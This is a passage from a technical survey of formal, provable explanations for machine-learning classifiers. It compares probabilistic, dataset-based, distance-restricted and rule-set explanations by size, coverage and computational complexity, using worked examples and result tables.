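A *probabilistic explanation* fixes features at the instance's values, as an AXp does, but only a share $\delta$ of the covered inputs has to keep the class. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, call a set $S$ of features a $\delta$-sufficient reason if

$$\Pr_z\big[\kappa(z) = c \mid z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big] \ge \delta.$$

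The input $z$ is drawn uniformly at random, so the probability is the share of covered inputs that keep the class. With $\delta = 1$, the definition reduces to that of weak abductive explanations. The usual aim is to find the fewest features that reach a given $\delta$, whereas Anchors maximises coverage.

One of their examples has five yes-or-no features. The classifier answers "yes" if $5x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3 + 2x_4 - x_5$ is at least 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 6, so the answer is "yes". Fixing features in order of how much they help gives:

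| Fixed features | Inputs covered | Inputs that keep the class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The exact explanation needs three features and covers four inputs. If only 85% of the covered inputs must get the same decision, features 1 and 3 are enough, and the explanation covers eight inputs with one exception, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Using only one feature doubles the coverage again to 16 inputs, but half of them are exceptions.

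The trade can be far better than this. In another of their examples, a classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features, the first with weight 1,000 and the others with weight 1 each. It answers "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. When all features are 1, every exact explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. Fixing the first feature alone gives a "yes" for more than 99.9999% of the covered inputs, because only 250 of the other 999 features have to be 1 and normally about half are. The explanation shrinks from 251 features to one, and its coverage grows by a factor of $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$.

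That depends on the features being independent. If the other 999 features all recorded the same fact, they would all be 0 or all be 1. If those two cases were equally common, the one-feature explanation would be wrong half the time. The reliability of a probabilistic explanation therefore depends on how accurate the assumed distribution of inputs is, while an exact explanation needs no such assumption.

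Allowing exceptions also breaks the deletion algorithm, because adding a feature can now make an explanation worse, which never happens with exact explanations. In the five-feature example, fixing feature 1 gives a share of 50%, but fixing features 1 and 2 gives only 37.5%, because the instance's value for feature 2 keeps the score down.

Suppose a machine has a switch and two dials, each with ten settings. A classifier outputs "safe" if the switch is on and either both dials are at 7 or neither is. In the instance, the switch is on and both dials are at 7, and $\delta$ is 80%.

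| Fixed features | Inputs covered | Share that is "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| switch and both dials | 1 | 100% |
| both dials | 2 | 50% |
| switch and one dial | 10 | 10% |
| switch | 100 | 82% |

The deletion algorithm tries to drop each feature in turn, fails every time and returns all three. It never finds that the switch alone is enough, because that would require dropping both dials at once. The explanation it returns covers one input instead of 100.

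As a result, even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is hard to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees, although a subset-minimal exact explanation of a tree can be found in polynomial time. They prove that it stays hard for neural networks and tree ensembles when the inputs come from a fixed dataset. The difficulty disappears if the share only has to reach $\delta$ on average over all instances, since adding a feature never lowers that average.

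Finding the explanation with the fewest features is hard even approximately. According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), finding an explanation within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size is NP-hard for decision trees and neural networks with $d$ features, for any $\alpha > 0$. Returning all $d$ features gives an explanation at most $d$ times the smallest size, so no efficient method can improve much on that guarantee in the worst case.

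Linear classifiers are easier because sampling gives a good estimate of the share, although calculating it exactly is still very hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues use a formula by which about 18,400 random inputs are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Their method works like the greedy one for smallest exact explanations, but it stops as soon as the estimated share is high enough.

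If the share is almost equal to $\delta$, an estimate cannot show whether it reaches $\delta$. The method therefore picks a random target within a small margin of $\delta$, which makes a near tie unlikely. With high probability, it finds a smallest explanation for that target in polynomial time. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a rejected loan applicant would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. They suggest that a lender that promises at least 95% aim slightly higher.

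### Checking only the recorded cases

Cooper and Amgoud also define explanations that must hold for every row of a dataset but need not hold for other inputs. A set of the instance's values counts as sufficient if every row that shares them has the instance's class. The method needs only the rows and the model's predictions for them, so it works for any black box.

The weaker guarantee is also fast to check. Checking one set against $m$ rows with $n$ features takes about $mn$ steps, and the deletion algorithm takes about $mn^2$. For Spambase, which has 4,601 emails and 57 features, the deletion algorithm takes about 15 million steps, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Even finding a coverage-based explanation takes polynomial time on a dataset, whereas for the full feature space the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

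Such explanations are often shorter because a dataset contains fewer counterexamples. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier outputs 1 if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, or if $f_3$ and $f_4$ are both 1. None of the dataset's six rows has $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so $f_1 = 1$ alone is enough to explain the output for the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), whereas an exact explanation also needs $f_2 = 1$.

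The explanation covers the same two rows of the dataset with or without $f_2$. Over the whole feature space, dropping $f_2$ raises coverage from four inputs to eight, but three of the four added inputs belong to the other class. These errors don't show up in the dataset because it contains none of the added inputs.

Precise measurements make this worse. If no two patients in a dataset have exactly the same weight, the condition "weight = 71.352 kg" covers only one row. No other row can contradict it, so it explains any decision about that patient with a single feature.

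Explanations of different decisions can also contradict each other. Suppose a classifier separates mammals from other animals, and the dataset contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus. The explanation for the mouse's class might be that it feeds its young with milk, and the explanation for the eagle's that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the first explanation implies that it is a mammal and the second that it is not.

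Cooper and Amgoud call the missing property *coherence*. A method is coherent if no possible input satisfies the explanations of two decisions with different classes. Exact explanations are always coherent, because an input that satisfied both would have to belong to both classes. None of the dataset-based versions is coherent, not even the coverage-based ones. The overlapping Anchors rules are also failures of coherence.

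Adding the platypus to the dataset would resolve this conflict. If the classifier labels it a mammal, "lays eggs" no longer explains the eagle's class and needs a further condition, such as having feathers. New rows can make the smallest explanation of a decision longer but never shorter. An explanation may therefore be short only because the dataset is small.

### Staying close to the instance

As noted earlier, proofs about neural networks often hold only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the instance. A set $X$ of features is a *distance-restricted explanation* if

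$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\max_i |x_i - v_i| \le \epsilon \ \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, every input within distance $\epsilon$ of the instance has the same class as the instance, so the explanation needs no features. But it then applies only to inputs almost identical to the instance.

The loss of coverage is enormous for images. Boumazouza and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 in their tests on MNIST, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each of the 784 pixels can vary over at most a tenth of its range. Even an explanation that fixed no pixels would cover at most $10^{-784}$ of the feature space, whereas it would cover all of it without the $\epsilon$ restriction.

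The FAME method speeds up the search by freeing many pixels at once. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could shift the result towards another class, and frees a group of pixels if their combined effect is too small to change the class. It then recalculates the limits with these pixels free and tries to free more. A slower exact method, VeriX+, can then remove any unnecessary pixels left in the explanation.

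The March 2026 paper compares FAME with VeriX+ on fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks. For GTSRB traffic signs, $\epsilon$ is only 0.01.

| Network | VeriX+: features | Seconds | FAME: features | Seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, CNN | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
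| GTSRB, FC | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but on the fully connected GTSRB network its explanations were about 6% larger. Speed is the clearer benefit, as FAME alone was up to 25 times as fast. The averages also leave out images whose class cannot change within $\epsilon$, which would have lowered every average because they need no fixed pixels.

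Bassan, Elboher and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They track the error this introduces, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on whether a pixel can be left free fails, they run the counterexample through the original network. If it is a counterexample there too, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise, they split some of the merged neurons and check again.

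With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, their explanations averaged 204 pixels, while those of the standard deletion algorithm averaged 409. On the traffic signs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, the averages were 231 and 502. Both methods arrive at the same explanation if they run to the end, so these differences reflect how far each had got when time ran out, not which one gives shorter explanations.

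### Asking for confidence as well

Chagas and colleagues strengthen the guarantee instead. For boosted trees, they require every covered input to get the instance's class with at least a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This is easy to confuse with a probabilistic explanation, which allows exceptions because it might require only that at least 95% of the covered inputs keep the class.

To test a set of features, a solver finds the least confident prediction among the inputs the set covers. Fixing another feature only removes inputs, so it can never lower the minimum confidence. The deletion algorithm therefore still works, but it solves one optimisation problem per feature instead of running the usual search for a counterexample.

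The June 2026 experiments used a required score of 25%, 50% or 75% of the instance's own score, which is the sum of the tree outputs. For predictions of the positive class, the table shows the average number of features and, in brackets, the average of the lowest confidence among the covered inputs. A confidence of 0.5 is the boundary between the classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary AXp | 25% of score | 50% of score | 75% of score |
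|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 3.52 (0.59) | 4.03 (0.70) | 4.38 (0.77) | 5.29 (0.81) |
| Adult | 4.86 (0.58) | 5.06 (0.71) | 5.60 (0.79) | 6.69 (0.84) |
| Mushroom | 3.30 (0.62) | 4.65 (0.91) | 6.03 (0.97) | 8.03 (0.99) |
| Spambase | 13.25 (0.52) | 15.15 (0.71) | 17.45 (0.83) | 19.12 (0.89) |

On Spambase, adding about six features to the explanations raised the guaranteed confidence from barely above the decision boundary to 0.89, close to the 0.92 average for the emails explained. Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because six features are only about 10% of the 57 available.

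The increase in explanation size looks less modest when measured by coverage, which is not reported. On the mushroom data, the strictest requirement added nearly five features. If every feature had two values, adding five would divide the coverage by 32.

Confidence can sometimes be raised without adding features. For 1% to 34% of the instances, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found an explanation of the same size with a higher guaranteed confidence. The better explanation may not contain all the original features, so Chagas and colleagues restart the search instead of adding to the original explanation. In one case from the Adult income dataset, the new explanation dropped age and occupation and added capital loss, working hours and marital status. It had six features instead of five, and the guaranteed confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.89.

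### Which sizes are comparable?

Each way of weakening the guarantee has a point at which an explanation with no features passes the test:

| Kind of explanation | No features are needed if |
|---|---|
| AXp | the model gives every input the same class |
| Probabilistic explanation or Anchors rule | the class makes up at least the required share of inputs |
| Dataset-based explanation | every row has the same class |
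| Distance-restricted explanation | no input within $\epsilon$ has another class |

Below that point, size still depends on the required share, the dataset or the distance, as well as on the decision. The Spambase averages of 1.24 for Anchors and 28.20 for AXps are not a fair comparison of conciseness, because Anchors rules allow exceptions and many may be nearly empty. An Anchors condition can also be a range, while an AXp fixes an exact value.

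Comparing FAME's 122 pixels for a digit with the 253 that Fernandes and Rocha report would be just as misleading. FAME's explanations hold only within 0.05 of the original brightness, while those of Fernandes and Rocha hold for all images. The models and tasks also differ, since the linear classifier only has to tell a 3 from an 8. Even two distance-restricted averages are comparable only if $\epsilon$ is the same and both methods had time to finish.

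The comparison between FAME and VeriX+ is fair because both explain the same networks with the same $\epsilon$, and so is the one by Chagas and colleagues, which changes only the required confidence. A similar test on one linear classifier could show the effect of the 95% target. For each instance, researchers would find the smallest exact explanation and the smallest probabilistic explanation with $\delta = 0.95$, then report coverage as well as size. Any difference would then come from the permitted exceptions, not from the failures of a sampled search.

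## Can one explanation serve many decisions?

Any explanation that covers more than its own instance also explains other decisions. The methods described so far start from a single instance, but a bank that has to account for a thousand rejections needs a few explanations that together cover them all. A handful is sometimes enough for recorded cases, though covering every possible input usually takes too many rules for people to read.

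### Fixing the width first

Inflation finds an AXp and then widens its values. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reverses the order. The user first chooses a margin $\delta_i$ for each feature, and the method then looks for a minimal set $E$ of features such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in E} |x_i - v_i| \le \delta_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

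A solver first checks whether the class is guaranteed when every feature stays within its margin. If not, no explanation with these margins exists. Otherwise, the usual deletion algorithm runs, except that the features it keeps can vary within their margins. This takes one more solver call than finding an ordinary AXp, whereas inflation in small steps may need hundreds.

For the classifier that answers "positive" if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, a margin of 0.3 around the instance (0.8, 0.8) lets both features go down to 0.5. This gives the largest possible box, which covers 0.25 of the square, whereas widening one feature at a time gave only 0.16. For the instance (0.9, 0.6), the largest equal margin that works is 0.25, and its box covers 0.175, less than the 0.24 from widening $x_1$ first. The user also has to guess the margin, and a guess that is slightly too large produces no explanation.

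The features in $E$ do not always form an AXp of the instance, although the paper states that they do. In the earlier example, the classifier answers "positive" if $x_1 \ge 0.9$, or if both features are at least 0.1, so the only AXp of (0.95, 0.5) is $\{x_1\}$. With a margin of 0.1, $x_1$ can fall to 0.85, so the explanation needs $x_2$ as well. This helps coverage, because widening the resulting box further, in either feature order, leads to the region that covers 0.81, which inflation from the AXp misses.

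In tests on small neural networks and five datasets, the method took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds per explanation, and inflation took 4.6 to 34.9 seconds. The paper reports that the faster explanations reached up to 20–50% of the area of the inflated ones, depending on the dataset. These percentages probably compare total widths. They can't be ratios of volumes, because one example reports a share of 43% even though the inflated explanation fixes a glass sample's potassium content to a single value and so has no volume.

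The margins were also narrow. On the wine data, at least half of the instances had an explanation with a margin of 0.09, the largest tested, but on the leaf data this was true only for margins up to 0.02. Even a margin of 0.09 on each side covers at most 18% of a feature's range, so an explanation with five features covers at most about 0.02% of the feature space.

The method explains a group of inputs with the same class by taking their average as the instance and making each margin proportional to the feature's standard deviation within the group. Suppose two high-risk patients in the running example are 62 and 78 years old and weigh 82 and 140. Their average age is 70 and their average weight is 111, with standard deviations of 8 and 29. With margins of one standard deviation, the explanation is "age 62 to 78 and weight 82 to 140", which is proven and covers both patients.

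The experiments used much smaller margins, at most 0.18 standard deviations in the main comparison. If a feature follows a bell curve, only about 14% of the group lies that close to the average, and far fewer members are that close on several features at once. According to the paper, its group explanations were not valid for every member.

AXps were better at showing which features matter to the group. The paper scores a feature by how many AXps contain it, giving more weight to short ones, and compares the group's ranking of features with those of its members. On the glass data, the average correlation was at least 0.70, compared with 0.36 for SHAP and 0.16 for LIME. On synthetic data, it was only a few hundredths higher than SHAP's.

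### Cases the user already knows

A person may find an explanation more convincing if it also covers cases whose correct class they already know. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) let users supply such reference cases with labels they believe are correct. An explanation of a positive decision is *k-anchored* if it is sufficient, covers at least $k$ positive reference cases and covers no negative ones. It is unrelated to Anchors and allows no exceptions.

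In their example, a classifier with four yes-or-no features labels the instance (1, 0, 0, 0) positive. The user supplies four positive and three negative reference cases. The instance has three AXps:

| AXp | Positive cases covered | Negative cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| third and fourth features are 0 | 1 | 1 |
| first is 1, second is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| first is 1, third is 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three explanations have two features and cover four of the 16 possible inputs, so they are tied on size and coverage. The reference cases favour the last one.

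The first AXp fails because it covers (0, 0, 0, 0), which the user labelled negative. The classifier labels this input positive, so the explanation is correct for the classifier, but the classifier's label conflicts with the user's. Leaving out such explanations may make the rest more persuasive, but it also hides what the user's labels show to be a model error, which someone auditing the model would want to see.

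Avoiding negative cases can also make explanations longer. If the user adds (1, 0, 0, 1) as a negative case, the three AXps no longer qualify. The best remaining explanations each have three features and cover one positive case.

The search for the explanation that covers the most reference cases alternates between two solvers, like the search for maximum inflated explanations. Each candidate is a set of the instance's values that covers enough positive cases and no negative ones. If a candidate is not sufficient, none of its subsets are either, so the next candidate must include a value outside it. If it is sufficient, the algorithm removes redundant values, counts the cases covered and looks for an explanation that covers at least one more. Deciding whether a $k$-anchored explanation exists is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for random forests and in NP for a single decision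 tree.

In the 2024 experiments, the algorithm always found the best explanation within a minute on seven of 14 datasets, but even the best explanations often covered few reference cases. On data about reoffending, with 5% of the training rows as reference cases, 50 of 100 decisions had no explanation that covered any reference case. With 20% of the rows, the number rose to 68, because adding reference cases also adds cases that an explanation must avoid. Many labels in this dataset probably contradicted the model, since the forests predicted poorly on it. For images of the digits 3 and 8, the search never finished in time, and the explanations it found covered about one of more than 600 reference cases.

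### Building a rule set from proven explanations

In *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) collect proven explanations until they cover a whole dataset. For each instance, they list all the threshold conditions of the boosted tree that it meets. A flower with a petal length of 3.9 cm, for example, might meet "at least 2.60", "below 4.75" and "below 4.95". They then run the deletion algorithm on these conditions instead of on features. If the algorithm drops "below 4.95" first, it may have to keep the stricter "below 4.75", so the order affects how general the rule is. Yu and colleagues sort the conditions by how often they hold among training rows of the same class, which produced more general rules and smaller rule sets.

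The main loop picks a row that no rule covers yet, computes a rule for it, and removes all the rows that the rule covers. With five of the irises in their example, it could go like this:

| Flower picked | Petal length, width | Rule | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 0.2 | length below 2.60: setosa | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9, 2.3 | length at least 4.95: virginica | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9, 1.1 | length 2.60 to below 4.95, width below 1.75: versicolor | 3 |
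| 4 | 4.8, 1.8 | length at least 2.60, width at least 1.75: virginica | 4 and 5 |

The last rule also covers flower 2, so the second rule is unnecessary for these five flowers. If the candidate rules are already known, a greedy cover algorithm can avoid such redundant rules. At each step, it picks the rule that covers the most uncovered cases. Here it starts with the last rule, which covers flowers 2, 4 and 5, and then adds one rule for flower 1 and one for flower 3.

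Greedy selection is not always optimal. Suppose rule A covers cases 1 to 4, rule B covers 1, 2 and 5, and rule C covers 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm starts with A and then has to add both B and C to cover all six cases, although B and C alone would have been enough. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but $K$ greedily chosen rules cover at least 63% as many cases as the best $K$ rules. Yu and colleagues use an exact solver to find the selection with the fewest conditions in total.

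Removing a rule can leave part of the feature space uncovered, even if the remaining rules cover every instance in the dataset. The four iris rules cover the whole feature space and reproduce the boosted tree exactly. Without the second rule, a flower with a petal length of 5.5 and a width of 1.5 matches none of the remaining rules.

### Fewer rules, shorter rules or wider coverage

In the 2023 experiments, covering the whole feature space was feasible on only six small datasets. The rule sets for these datasets matched the boosted trees but were long, with 214 conditions for iris and 3,614 for a thyroid dataset. Explanations of individual decisions were still short, averaging 3.0 conditions for iris and 4.9 for thyroid.

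Yu and colleagues covered only the training rows of 59 datasets and then tried to shrink the result. The table gives average numbers of conditions. The last column follows from how the rules are built. Removing any condition from a proven rule lets in a counterexample, so the shortened rule is no longer proven.

| Version | Whole rule set | Explanation of one decision | All rules proven |
|---|---|---|---|
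| Original | 620.8 | 240.9 | yes |
| Unneeded rules removed | 584.4 | 234.5 | yes |
| Rules shortened | 213.3 | 26.2 | no |
| Rules shortened, unneeded ones removed | 157.5 | 25.3 | no |
| Rules shortened further, more errors allowed | 118.5 | 12.1 | no |

Removing whole rules keeps the proofs but reduces the length only a little. Nearly all the reduction comes from shortening the rules and checking them against the training rows, which gives up the guarantee that they hold across the whole feature space.

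The original rule sets covered every training row but must have left at least a fifth of the test rows uncovered. The boosted trees classified 77.3% of the test rows correctly on average, while no version of the rule sets exceeded 57.5%. A proven rule always agrees with the boosted tree, so the original rule sets can only do worse on rows that none of their rules covers.

Like all exact explanations, the proven rules are coherent, but shortening them puts this at risk too.

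For large models, computing the rules is the main obstacle. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) report that computing one proven explanation of a large tree ensemble for handwritten digits takes more than 3,000 seconds on average. At that rate, a set of 100 rules would take about three and a half days. Explaining one of their more accurate rule ensembles takes about 1,000 seconds, and explaining a less accurate one takes about 25. Audemard et al. (2026) start from an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, and correct it step by step so that it agrees with a boosted tree on more and more inputs.

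### How many explanations does a set of images need?

The May 2026 study of concept-based explanations by Canizales and colleagues measures directly how far a few explanations go. Let $B$ be one of their groups of images on which a model behaves the same way, and let $B_X$ be the images in $B$ for which $X$ is an explanation. The coverage by $K$ explanations is

$$\mathrm{MaxCov}(K) = \max_{|S| = K}\ \Big|\bigcup_{X \in S} B_X\Big|,$$

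the largest number of images that any $K$ explanations cover between them. Canizales and colleagues estimate it with the greedy algorithm.

They compared up to three methods of erasing concepts on four such groups. For each group, five or fewer explanations from at least one method covered every image. The next best method needed at most ten. A few explanations applied to many images, while many others applied to only a few.

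These results are less general than they sound because Canizales and colleagues chose the explanations and measured their coverage on the same images, and left out images for which even the full list of concepts did not preserve the prediction. As a check, they split the images in half and found that the most frequent explanations were mostly the same in both halves. They did not report how many new images the five chosen explanations would cover.

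Their plot of size against the coverage of single explanations shows the advantage described earlier for explanations with one or two concepts. The search may have contributed to this, because one of the three search methods tried only sets of up to two concepts, making the search more thorough for short explanations.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts and the chosen method of erasing them. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts there are far too many combinations to test, so Canizales and colleagues test only the case in which all the others are erased. The guarantee therefore also depends on their assumption that restoring a concept never changes the prediction away from the original class, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

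An explanation's coverage here counts only the images that passed this test, so a set of concepts that works for 500 images might fail on the next one. A proven iris rule, by contrast, holds for every flower that meets its conditions.

### Explaining a class without an instance

An explanation can also start from a class. For models with yes-or-no features, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, define a *global abductive explanation* of a class $c$ as a choice of values $\tau_i$ for a set $S$ of features such that

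$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = \tau_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

A global explanation is defined like a sufficient set, except that its values are freely chosen instead of taken from the instance. Every AXp, together with its values, is therefore a global explanation. Conversely, a global explanation with no redundant conditions is an AXp of every input that satisfies its conditions. The smallest global explanation is the smallest AXp across all inputs in the class, and with yes-or-no features it also has the widest coverage.

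The college in the example admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of high grades, work experience or a previous application. The smallest global explanation for a rejection is "did not pass", which covers eight of the nine kinds of rejected applicant. The ninth kind passed but has none of the other three qualifications, so it needs the longer explanation "no high grades, no work experience and no previous application". Together, the two explanations cover every rejection.

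The difficulty of finding such explanations depends mainly on the type of model. Ordyniak and colleagues show that, for a single decision tree, finding a global explanation without redundant conditions takes only polynomial time, as does finding an AXp. To test a set of values, an algorithm removes the branches that those values rule out and checks whether all the remaining leaves have the same class.

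Finding a smallest explanation is hard even for a tree. The local version, finding a smallest AXp, is NP-hard. For the global version, Ordyniak and colleagues rule out a polynomial-time algorithm under a standard assumption, but could not establish whether the problem is NP-hard. Trying every set of $k$ features is manageable when $k$ is small. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three but about ten billion sets of ten. Their results suggest that the running time of any algorithm will have an exponent that grows with $k$.

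Decisions made by sets and lists of if-then rules are harder to explain than those made by trees, although the rules look simpler. Even finding an explanation without redundant conditions is coNP-hard, including when no rule has more than three conditions. It is already hard to check whether an explanation with no conditions is enough, because this requires checking whether the rules together give every possible input the same class. That check is easy for a tree because its paths don't overlap and together cover every input. The difficulty matters less for the rule sets of Yu and colleagues, since any unshortened rule that applies to an input is already a proven explanation of the boosted tree's decision.

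Tree ensembles stay hard to explain even if every tree is small, but they become manageable if the number of trees is small too. If only the number of trees is small, one can merge them into a single tree and explain that tree. Merging three trees with 20 leaves each gives a tree with at most 8,000 leaves, but for 100 such trees the limit is $20^{100}$.

### What people make of short and broad explanations

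The arguments for short explanations and for broad ones both depend on how people read explanations, and there is little direct evidence about that. A crowdsourcing experiment with about 3,000 judgements found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains participants slightly preferred longer ones. However, people may find a rule plausible without being able to use it to predict what a model will do.

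Another user study, more directly relevant to coverage, tested whether people understood the information an explanation gave and what it left open. Participants were appropriately confident when an explanation stated the information, but those who misinterpreted an explanation tended to be overconfident. A reader might similarly take an AXp for a 65-year-old who weighs 85 as a statement about older patients in general. Stating a proven range would make the limits explicit, but whether this prevents such mistakes is untested.

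No published user study seems to have compared provable explanations of different size or coverage, and researchers use substitutes instead. Yu and colleagues measure interpretability by counting conditions. Audemard and colleagues aim to persuade users, but in their experiments they drew the reference cases at random from the training data. Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each class. Some of their most widely applicable explanations made little sense; for satellite photographs of annual crops that the image classifier CLIP recognised correctly, the five explanations that covered the most images included "fairy" and "coal".
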